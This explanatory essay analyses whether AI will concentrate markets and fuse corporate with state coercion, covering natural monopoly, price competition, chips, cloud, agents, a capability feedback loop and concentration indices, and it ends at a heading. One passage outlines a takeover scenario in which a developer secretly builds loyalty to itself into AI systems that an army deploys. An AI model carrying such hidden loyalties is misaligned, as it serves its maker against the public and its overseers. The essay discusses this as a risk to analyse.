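# AI, monopoly power and the merging of corporate and state coercion

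## What are monopoly power and state coercion, and why are they discussed together?

Monopoly power is the power of a firm that faces little or no competition. State coercion is the power of a government to make people obey, as a last resort by sending police or soldiers. In most democracies, different people hold these powers, and governments use the law to restrain the largest firms by blocking mergers, capping prices and fining companies that break the rules. The concern with artificial intelligence (AI) is that a few companies may become so rich, and so useful to governments, that the law no longer restrains them and companies and governments start using force for each other's ends. Estimating how likely this is takes economics, political theory and a fair amount of guesswork about where the technology is going.

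### Market power and natural monopoly

Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. It comes in degrees, and a firm can have it without being the only seller. According to *Monopoly and Market Power*, a Regulation Body of Knowledge reference page on utility regulation, such a firm holds its output below the competitive level, which raises the price and earns the firm more than it needs to satisfy its lenders and shareholders. One standard measure regulators use is the Lerner index, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, as a share of the price. Another is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, which is highest when one firm has the whole market.

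Some markets tend towards a single seller because of their costs. The usual example is a water network. Most of its expense is the fixed cost of pipes and reservoirs, which stays the same however much water people use. Once the pipes are laid, the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of connecting and supplying one more household, is small. Suppose a network for a town of 100,000 households costs £10 million a year, plus £20 for each household served. One company serving the whole town has an average cost of £120 per household (£100 + £20). If two companies each build their own full network and win half the town, the average cost rises to £220 (£200 + £20). In general, with fixed cost F, marginal cost c and q customers, the average cost is F/q + c, which falls as q grows.

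A natural monopoly is a market, like this one, that a single firm can serve more cheaply than several could. In textbook economics, the efficient price equals marginal cost, but at £20 per household the company would lose its entire £10 million every year. It has to charge at least £120 to cover its costs, and with no rival and no regulator it will charge much more.

England and Wales have had this problem since 1989, when the Thatcher government turned ten public water authorities into private companies. According to the Institute for Government's *Ofwat*, these companies still hold regional monopolies over households because the cost of pipes and reservoirs keeps newcomers out. Ofwat, the regulator, says it exists because of the risk of high prices and poor service. Every five years it caps what each company may charge. It can also fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, and in May 2025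 it fined Thames Water £122.7 million. The government now plans to replace Ofwat with a new regulator, but a public body with legal powers would still oversee private monopolies.

A monopoly need not do much harm if outsiders can easily take its place. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) defines a market as perfectly contestable when entry is free and exit is costless. Free entry means that a newcomer has no disadvantage in technique or perceived product quality, and costless exit means that it can recover whatever it spent on entering. If the incumbent is making large profits, an outsider can then undercut it, collect the gains and leave before prices adjust, which Baumol called hit-and-run entry. Because the incumbent knows this, even a lone seller can earn no more than a normal return.

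Water supply is far from contestable, because a rival that digs up the town to lay a second set of pipes can't recover the cost of digging if the business fails. Economists call this a sunk cost. Baumol warned that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and he offered the idea as a benchmark. In everyday use, a market is more or less contestable depending on how much the threat of new entrants disciplines even a dominant firm.

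### Frontier models and the firms that make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Compute is the computing capacity developers use to train and run these models, in practice specialised chips in very large data centres. The main American developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Chinese developers include Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhipu AI and Moonshot. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

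Fewer companies supply the hardware. The policy researchers Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Google both develops models and owns data centres that other developers need.

### Coercion, and Weber's definition of the state

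Philosophers usually start from force when they define coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. It is harder to say which threats count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces a tradition, from Thomas Aquinas through Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant, that ties coercion to violence and to the state's power to punish. In 1966, the philosopher J. R. Lucas treated imprisonment as the standard case because it works however stubbornly people resist. John Stuart Mill had taken a wider view a century earlier, writing that people "might as well be imprisoned" as shut out from earning a living.

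Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis of coercion is still the usual starting point, and it can also be read Mill's way. Somewhat simplified, one person coerces another when they credibly threaten a bad consequence for some action and the other person refrains from it partly to avoid that consequence. These conditions don't require violence, so a threat of dismissal can meet them.

A workable definition of coercion has to be fairly broad: making people comply by force or by the credible threat of force, imprisonment or loss of livelihood. Physical force and economic pressure still differ, because a firm can dismiss a worker or refuse to serve a customer but cannot lawfully lock either of them up. Economic pressure is also weaker when people have good alternatives. Someone who loses a job can look for another, and a business whose AI supplier cuts it off can go to a competitor. Monopoly takes away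 those alternatives. If a town has only one employer, or an essential product has only one supplier, a refusal can hurt almost as much as a legal penalty. Economic pressure is also backed by state force, since a company that shuts someone out of its premises will call the police if that person refuses to leave.

The standard account of who may use physical force comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he argued that the state must be defined by its means rather than its aims. He defined it as the group of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. The claim has to succeed, so a government that has lost half its country to militias is a doubtful case. The monopoly covers only legitimate force, so a state can have a high murder rate and still hold it.

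In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber wrote that institutions and individuals other than the state have a right to use force only as far as the state permits. For example, the law lets a security guard at a data centre eject intruders and limits how the guard may do it. A company with its own soldiers is a harder case. Either the state has licensed it, and what matters is who controls the licence, or it has become a rival to the state.

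### The argument as a chain of four claims

Economists and AI policy writers have each defended parts of an argument that connects monopoly to force. Assembled, it runs as follows:

1. AI concentrates markets, leaving a few firms with lasting market power.
2. Concentrated markets give those firms political influence.
3. Political influence becomes a share in the use of force.
4. AI removes the human cooperation that used to limit that force.

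*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) makes the best-developed economic argument that the AI market tends towards concentration. A frontier model, like a water network, costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to run for one more customer. But the cost of building a frontier model, unlike that of a water network, keeps rising steeply, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra argue that this increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly. The market is also growing, however, and they do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than the cost of building a model.

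When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, which is a reason to be wary of confident answers. One of those laboratories was xAI, which reached the top three of a popular ranking within 17 months of Elon Musk founding it in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra took its rise as a sign of how contestable the market is for someone willing to spend enough. But if only billionaires and giant companies can threaten to enter, competition may keep prices down and still leave very few owners in control of the industry.

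Concentration in AI markets would matter even if it had no effect on politics. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the productivity gains that economists expect from AI depend on broad access to powerful and affordable tools, which in turn depends largely on markets staying open to new entrants. Korinek and Vipra concede that if AI has only small economic effects, as some economists expect, its market structure would matter little in economic history.

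Market power can become political power in a familiar way, because wealth buys influence. *Extreme power concentration*, by the non-profit careers adviser 80,000 Hours, describes this as a way for the richest to set themselves up for larger gains in power. Governments today also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented workers pay more tax. More speculatively, that reason would disappear if AI companies came to provide most of the revenue. The world is a long way from this, since by 80,000 Hours' count no company yet earns as much as 1% of world output. Monopoly does not by itself give a company control over government. Thames Water has no competitor for its household customers, but its regulator still fined it. Companies can also gain influence without a monopoly, when several rivals want the same thing from a government and lobby for it together.

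Going from influence to force is a bigger step. A company might win every argument about tax or planning permission and still be unable to give a police officer an order. On Weber's definition, a firm can gain the use of force in two ways. The state can permit it to use force or invite it to help, or the firm can gain power over the people and machines that carry out the state's orders. 80,000 Hours describes an extreme version of the second, in which a developer secretly builds loyalty to itself into AI systems that an army later deploys. It acknowledges that such scenarios may sound far-fetched and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Milder arrangements, such as contracts to supply surveillance or weapons, are much easier to imagine but much harder to classify. Political scientists' theories of oligarchy and state capture are partly meant to classify them.

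Rulers have long needed other people's cooperation because nobody can police a country alone. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might refuse an order or plot a coup, and below them on large numbers of ordinary people. Company leaders similarly depend on boards and executives. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could replace these coalitions, and they use the term "human redundancy" for the wider loss of leverage people would suffer once machines do the work, the fighting and the law enforcement. The Manhattan Project, as 80,000 Hours notes, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Everyone in such a workforce needs some persuading that the work is at least acceptable, whereas an AI workforce might not need persuading.

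This is still a forecast. Armies may keep people in the chain of command, or developers may build military systems that follow the law and refuse illegal orders. Strong competition could also spread equally capable AI widely enough that no single group gets ahead.

Each of the four claims can fail while the others hold. AI markets might concentrate under a government that regulates them as firmly as the water supply. Firms might gain great influence and use it only to make money. A dictator might replace conscripts with machines built by a state laboratory, with no private monopoly involved. The full argument needs all four claims, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone who gives the first claim a 70% chance, and each later claim a 70% chance if the ones before it hold, should give the full argument about a 24% chance.

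That sum leaves out other routes to the same end, such as the dictator's, and assumes the chain runs in only one direction. 80,000 Hours expects the links to reinforce one another, because whoever controls a government or a leading company can more easily amass wealth and control what people know. On that view, a small early political success could produce the market concentration that the argument starts from.

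## Why might AI favour the firms with the most resources?

AI could give a few firms lasting market power for several reasons at once, and Korinek and Vipra reviewed the main ones in 2024. Most are familiar from older industries with high fixed costs or many users. The exception is a loop in which a developer uses its best model to build a better one. This loop could matter more than all the others and is the hardest to measure.

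### Fixed costs and the number of survivors

The cost of an AI model has three parts. Pre-training, in which the developer builds a general model from a vast amount of text, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, is a much smaller fixed cost per job. Inference, the computing used to answer each request, is the variable cost. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) that its GPT-4o model produced, which was probably close to the company's own cost of producing them.

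Pre-training costs have risen very fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that Google spent $130 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and that such spending had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. At that rate, a single training run in 2030 would cost around $350 billion. They also cite a range of two to three times a year, and the low end would put the cost in 2030 at about $17 billion. Several companies could pay $17 billion, but few if any could pay $350 billion. The case for natural monopoly therefore depends heavily on the future growth rate, which nobody knows. Growth does have to slow eventually, because no industry can grow faster than the economy forever.

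A developer can also spread the cost of pre-training over many markets, since the same model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in code. Economists call this economies of scope. It favours a large company that sells in many markets over a small one that serves a single market, such as dentists.

A simple model shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. If customers spend a total of S whatever the price, and n identical firms supply them, the price settles at n/(n − 1) times marginal cost. Each firm takes in S/n, spends all but 1/n of that on production, and has S/n² left to pay its fixed cost F. Firms keep entering as long as S/n² covers F, so the market supports about √(S/F) firms.

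With a market size of S = 100 and a fixed cost of F = 4, five firms survive. Each has 100/25 = 4 left over, which exactly covers its fixed cost. If a sixth firm entered, none of them could cover it. If the market doubles to S = 200 while the fixed cost quadruples to F = 16, the square root of 200/16 is about 3.5, so only three firms survive. Customers are spending twice as much but have two fewer suppliers, and the markup over marginal cost has risen from 25% to 50%. A market can therefore become more concentrated as it grows.

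The economic model takes development spending, F, as given, but real developers choose how much to spend. A rise in market size, S, gives each of them a reason to spend more on a better AI model, so it may also raise F. In that case, market growth would bring in few new firms.

But F is much lower for a firm that doesn't need to be at the frontier. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly and the models behind them to face intense competition. They were partly answering a leaked memo by a senior Google engineer, who had claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier to protect it. Meta's early strategy fits this distinction. Its first Llama model, in February 2023, was clearly behind the frontier, and the company earned its money from advertising, so it gave its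 models away.

Fixed costs could also fall at the frontier. etailment's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) mentions more efficient training, better algorithms and smaller specialised models as possible causes, with the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the usual example of a firm that built a strong model without the resources of a large American company.

### Price wars between similar models

Bertrand competition is much harsher than Cournot competition, in which every firm earns something above its marginal cost. Under Bertrand competition, firms set prices for identical products, and every customer buys from the cheapest firm. If one firm charges more than marginal cost, a rival can undercut it by a penny and take the whole market. Two firms are enough to drive the price down to marginal cost, at which point neither recovers any of its fixed cost, so with F = 4 each loses 4.

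A second firm will stay out if it expects a price war that would prevent it from recovering its training costs, and the first firm can then charge monopoly prices. So the fiercer the price competition would be, the fewer firms the market may support. Baumol argued that a monopolist may keep prices low if other firms can enter quickly, undercut it and leave without losing their investment. That threat is weak in AI because most of the cost of training a model is sunk.

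In late 2024 the market looked close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until prices fall to marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra report that in a popular ranking, where users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which, OpenAI's top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-placed model. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. Some suspected prices were below cost, though this is hard to establish in a young industry.

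AI companies were presumably willing to lose money because they expected the price war to end. Korinek and Vipra compare them with the internet platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those platforms competed at a loss for years until they ran out of money, and the few that survived went on to earn monopoly profits. If the AI market develops similarly, the firms best able to sustain losses will be those with a profitable business elsewhere, such as search advertising or office software. Low prices today would then be weak evidence that the market will stay competitive.

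The obvious reply is that AI models aren't identical. According to etailment, a study by the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues found that the supply of commercial models was growing fast, inference prices were falling steeply, and no model was ahead in every use. If one model is best for programming and another for legal research, each developer can charge a little above cost without losing all its customers, and several can survive. But falling prices and variety don't show whether any developer is recovering the cost of training.

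In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) builds four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Frontier developers earn the profits that their valuations assume only if models stay distinct and expensive to build. If models are interchangeable but still expensive, only a few giant companies can produce them, and most of the value goes to whoever owns the infrastructure. Gahntz calls this case "Brent Crude AI", after the oil benchmark. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four scenarios, so even a price war among developers could leave these suppliers with a lot of market power.

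### Scarce chips, data and people

Even a well-funded newcomer may be unable to enter the market if incumbents already hold what it needs to buy, and chips are the clearest example. Korinek and Vipra expected access to compute to remain a bottleneck for years, because chip factories need highly specialised equipment and a few near-monopolists control the main stages of production. A developer that ordered its chips early has an advantage that a rival with the same budget can't immediately match.

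Shortages also attract investment. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for its semiconductor industry in 2022, the European Union followed with €43 billion, and China's latest state fund was worth $47.5 billion. High chip prices also give private firms a reason to expand. This makes the chip shortage more likely to ease in the long run, but factories take years to build, and AI companies make their major investment decisions much faster than that.

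Data has also become scarcer, because developers have used up much of the good public text on the internet and publishers are closing off what they can. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Google can still train on YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on X, but a start-up has no equivalent source.

A newcomer that lacks text for training can generate some of its own. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models produce, and one estimate before GPT-5 came out was that such data would make up about 70% of its training material. But generating data takes compute, so the newcomer then needs more chips, which were already scarce. A lack of data is less of an obstacle in fine-tuning, where the useful data often belongs to the customer. A hospital has its own treatment records and a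 manufacturer has its own production history, and either can take them to whichever developer it prefers.

Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they tend to go to the organisations with the most computing power. Korinek and Vipra describe access to compute as a recruiting tool, since ambitious researchers want to work on the best models and alongside others who do. Newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them away. Universities, which train new researchers, are also losing people to industry. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

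Large companies have sometimes hired most of a start-up's staff at once. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect the start-ups had realised that the market would support only a few developers.

Still, talent seems to me a weaker barrier than compute, because people are harder to keep than chips. A group of OpenAI employees who disliked the company's direction left and founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI before he founded xAI. Researchers who move take their knowledge with them, and a good engineer can make a training run cheaper. However, both Anthropic and xAI also needed a great deal of money.

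### Learning from users

AI models have a data feedback loop. More users produce more data about what people ask and which answers they like, the developer uses this data to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Social networks tend towards monopoly because people join the one their friends use, but this effect is much weaker for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gains little directly when a stranger signs up.

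How much user data helps the leading firm depends on how quickly extra data stops being useful. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed in 2024 that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to more data fall fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's quality, out of 100, is 100 − 100/D, where D is the number of user conversations in millions. A leader with 100 million conversations scores 99, and a laggard with 10 million scores 90. If both double their data, the leader goes to 99.5 and the laggard to 95. The leader collected ten times as much new data, but its advantage fell from 9 points to 4.5.

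If returns to data diminished more slowly, the leader would stay ahead or pull away, so whether Gans's result applies depends on how fast they diminish in practice. Korinek and Vipra add that user data is not the main source of improvement in these models. On this evidence, the data loop is one of the weaker reasons to expect a monopoly, at least for general chatbots. It could matter more in a rare medical use, where developers still learn something from each new case.

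### Owning the neighbouring businesses

Vertical integration means that one firm controls several stages of production, through ownership or contract. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail and its search engine. Other firms integrate partially by contract. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier through its investment in the company, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was also developing competing models, could use this position to stifle OpenAI.

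The main danger is foreclosure, in which an integrated firm denies its rivals something they need. It might refuse to sell them compute or keep them from reaching customers. Meta is an example of the second. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered it to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). The order was interim and based on a first view of the evidence, and the Commission had not yet reached a full decision.

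Integration can also make customers better off. Suppose a chip company and an AI developer are both monopolists, neither has any marginal cost of its own, and the number of customers is 100 minus the final price. If they are separate, the chip company charges 50, the developer adds its own markup, and customers pay 75. A merged company would charge only 50 and earn more in total, because the higher price drove away too many customers. Economists call this the elimination of double markups. The benefit is real, but the example assumes there was no competition to lose. If the chip company supplied several developers and a merger gave it a reason to cut off the others, customers could end up worse off.

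Controlling access to customers may matter most for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or sending email on a person's behalf. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* reports that France's competition authority examined agents in July 2026 and found that launching one is fairly cheap, because a newcomer can rent someone else's model or use an open-weight one. Reaching users is harder, because the largest technology companies build their own agents into the operating systems, browsers and office software that people already have.

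### Leaving a personal agent

People often stay with a product out of habit. Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly subscriptions make AI users even more likely to stay, because someone who has already paid for one chatbot has little reason to pay for a second. Switching is still easy, since a user can open a different website and type the same question.

Agents could be much harder to leave, which is the central worry in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. Max von Thun, who co-wrote the report, argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that developers need a new source of lasting profit because their models are becoming interchangeable. An agent that knows a person's tastes and can access their bank, calendar and email could provide it. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, his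 colleague George Colville (2026) expects a dominant agent to charge merchants high commissions and favour companies that pay for placement.

The cost of switching puts a rough limit on how badly a supplier can treat its users. Suppose a woman would need ten hours to set up a new agent and teach it her preferences, and she values her time at £15 an hour. Her present supplier can then take up to £150 more from her than an equally good rival would, through higher prices or worse service, before she has a reason to leave. But rivals can anticipate that £150, so they will compete for her before she chooses a supplier, perhaps by offering the first year free. Lock-in therefore moves some of the competition to before customers choose, which favours firms that can afford to give many of them a free first year.

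An alternative already exists. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps the user's memory, preferences and connections on the user's own device and sends each task to whichever model the user picks. The user can switch models with a one-line command and lose nothing. OpenClaw comes close to the user-controlled agents that Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) had called for in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. Nvidia and several Chinese companies have since launched similar products. Many developers also support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, although Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* points out that the big developers are building their own directories of approved services on top of it.

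An open agent still needs other companies to give it access, and many won't. Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site* reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* reports that Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights, and that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America are blocking outside agents from customer accounts. Meta, meanwhile, has made deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy.

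These refusals make a single all-powerful agent less likely, since Amazon can evidently hold out against a company as large as Meta. They also mean that access has to be negotiated, which favours large companies because they have much more to offer than a volunteer project does. Interoperability rules could change that. The Commission has ordered Google to open parts of Android to rival assistants, though Google has appealed.

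Some analysts do not expect lock-in to prevail. Riley's *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (2026) finds the AI market remarkably open compared with earlier technologies, and the law-and-economics think tank ICLE takes the rapid release of new models as a sign of intense rivalry. Yet Riley also thinks that access to personal data now matters more than the model itself, which is close to von Thun's starting point. Von Thun, in turn, concedes that the market for agents is still competitive, so the two disagree mostly about how long that will last. The large developers have sold consumer agents only since mid-2026, too short a time to see whether people stay with a bad one.

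### The intelligence feedback loop

The last mechanism is specific to AI. Programmers and researchers at AI companies use AI models in their own work, so a lab with a better internal model should build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop. If it is strong enough, the leading lab pulls further ahead until no one can compete with it. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

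A leading AI lab may extend its lead if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. In a toy model of this condition, a lab's capability, A, grows at a percentage rate of k × A^β, where k is a constant and β (beta) reflects the balance between two effects. Better models speed up research, which raises β, while easy improvements run out, which lowers it. When β is above 0, a more capable lab grows at a faster percentage rate than a less capable one, so its proportional lead widens. The lead shrinks when β is below 0 and stays the same when β is 0.

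Suppose the leader starts at A = 2, the follower starts at A = 1, and k is 10% a year. If β = 0.5, the leader initially grows at 14.1% a year (10% times the square root of 2) and the follower at 10%. If β = −0.5, the leader initially grows at 7.1% a year and the follower still grows at 10%.

So far the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is unrealistic. Staff change jobs, researchers publish, and rivals study each other's products. Economists call these spillovers. The simplest way to add them is to let the follower also gain a fixed share of the gap between the two labs each year. With continuous growth, the results after ten years are:

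| Case | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower (2.0 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, no spillovers | 23.3 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| β = 0, no spillovers | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| β = −0.5, no spillovers | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| β = 0.5, follower gains 5% of the gap a year | 23.3 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| β = 0.5, follower gains 10% of the gap a year | 23.3 | 13.6 | 1.7 |

Fairly small spillovers can offset a strong loop for a long time. With spillovers of 10% a year, the follower ends the decade proportionally closer to the leader than it began. But the leader's proportional lead starts to grow again after about year seven, because the loop keeps getting stronger while the spillover rate stays the same. The model also breaks down if it runs much longer, because with β = 0.5 the leader's capability becomes infinite shortly after year 14. In reality, a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would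 limit growth well before then.

Without spillovers, the follower stays the same number of years behind, whatever β is, because both labs move along the same curve. With β = 0.5, the delay is a little under six years throughout. But the same delay matters more when capability is growing faster. A lab six months behind in a slow field can still sell its product, but six months could be decisive if capability were doubling every few weeks.

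Spillovers depend partly on what labs choose to share. Most AI labs published their methods quite freely until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Korinek and Vipra report that competition has since ended this practice. Selling a model also weakens the loop, because rivals' engineers can use it too. The leader gains most by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the revenue from selling it. A lab with rich backers can afford this for longer.

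There is little evidence on how strong the loop is, and much of it comes from the labs themselves. In 2024 Google said that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models lead under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

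Those two findings are more compatible than they might seem. If 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This treats a share of the work as a share of the time, which is only roughly right. To double the pace this way, AI would have to remove half the time research takes. The remaining half would include the tasks people find hardest to hand over and the time spent waiting for experiments to run.

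Faster progress at one lab would not by itself show that competition is weakening, because its rivals may be speeding up just as much. A proportional lead that keeps growing would be a clearer sign, but OpenAI's early lead with GPT-4 shrank.

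## Is the AI industry becoming more concentrated?

Some layers of the AI industry are becoming more concentrated and others less. Models run on specialised chips, mostly in data centres owned by a few cloud companies, and other firms build applications on top of the models. OpenAI's lead in models has shrunk since GPT-4, but whether that layer is becoming more or less concentrated depends on whether market share is measured in words or in dollars.

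### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same score, which is 3.3 here.

American competition agencies now treat a market as highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on blockchain markets, explains that the threshold was 2,500 from 2010 until December 2023. A study that uses the old threshold can classify a market as less concentrated than the agencies now would.

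Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured most layers of the industry on this scale:

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI chips (calculated below) | about 7,000 | 1.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
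| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

The figure for AI chips is calculated from the 83% share by value that Stead and Hobbs report for Nvidia in early 2026. The square of 83 is 6,889, and the remaining 17% can add at most 289.

A high concentration score doesn't prove that a firm has market power, because customers may have chosen it for making a better product. The score also depends on how the market is defined and what is counted. Akimitsu defends the high scores for chip-making by arguing that each covers a single step with few or no substitutes. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates an HHI from the number of business relationships each company has, and warns that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

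### Chips

Nvidia's accounts suggest it has a lot of market power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), its revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was about double that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so a product it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. If that $25 is close to marginal cost, Nvidia's Lerner index (its markup as a share of the price) is about 0.75. Part of the markup pays for designing the next chip, so it isn't all monopoly profit, but net income was still $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

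Nvidia's biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that build cloud data centres on the largest scale. Nvidia's data-centre sales to them grew by 71% over the year, while those to everyone else grew by 195%, so the hyperscalers' share of this revenue fell from about 69% to 56%. Nvidia now has a wider choice of customers and depends less on any one of them.

The strongest challenge to Nvidia comes from Google, a customer that also makes its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022 and that TPUs provide about three quarters of this, which would make them about 19% of the world total. This is compatible with Nvidia's 83% share of the market by value, because the two figures cover different periods and Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its own chips. Google has also begun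 supplying TPUs to some of its cloud customers, and AMD, another chip designer, has struck large deals with AI labs.

Any rival to Nvidia needs the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and three firms make essentially all of it. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Samsung expects the memory shortage to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Nvidia may already have reserved much of the memory that a newcomer with a better chip would need.

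The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and a newer kind of processor. Such an offer would be hard to refuse during a shortage, and it could extend Nvidia's dominance to a second market. The department has not accused Nvidia of anything. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) described antitrust efforts against the company in several countries as largely stalled.

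Nvidia's suppliers are even more concentrated. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another does close to 90% of the advanced packaging. Akimitsu argues that the danger at these chokepoints is losing the supply, since even a steep price rise would do little damage. If an input makes up 2% of a data centre's cost, doubling its price raises the total cost by 2%, but withdrawing it stops construction. The ability to refuse service therefore gives such a supplier, and any government that can give it orders, more power than the supplier's revenue would suggest.

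### Cloud and data centres

The largest cloud companies are spending at a rate few others could match. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026) counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. For all of 2026, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, though not all of this spending is on AI.

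Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds is hard to reconcile with this estimate, because it would leave very little for Meta and Oracle, which are both among the biggest buyers of chips. Stead and Hobbs may be counting capacity that the three companies rent, or using figures from a later date.

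Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, is losing ground to its two main rivals. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 28%, compared with 40% for Microsoft's Azure and 63% for Google Cloud. If those rates continued, the three would become more equal in size, which would lower the HHI, but they would also take business from smaller providers, which would raise it. An HHI of 1,410 for cloud computing is consistent with a market in which several large providers compete hard and small ones lose market share each year.

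Companies that own AI compute also rent it to others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta probably used less than half. A newcomer can therefore rent capacity that no leading lab is using, though probably from a company that sells competing models or owns part of a competing lab.

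### Models, by tokens and by dollars

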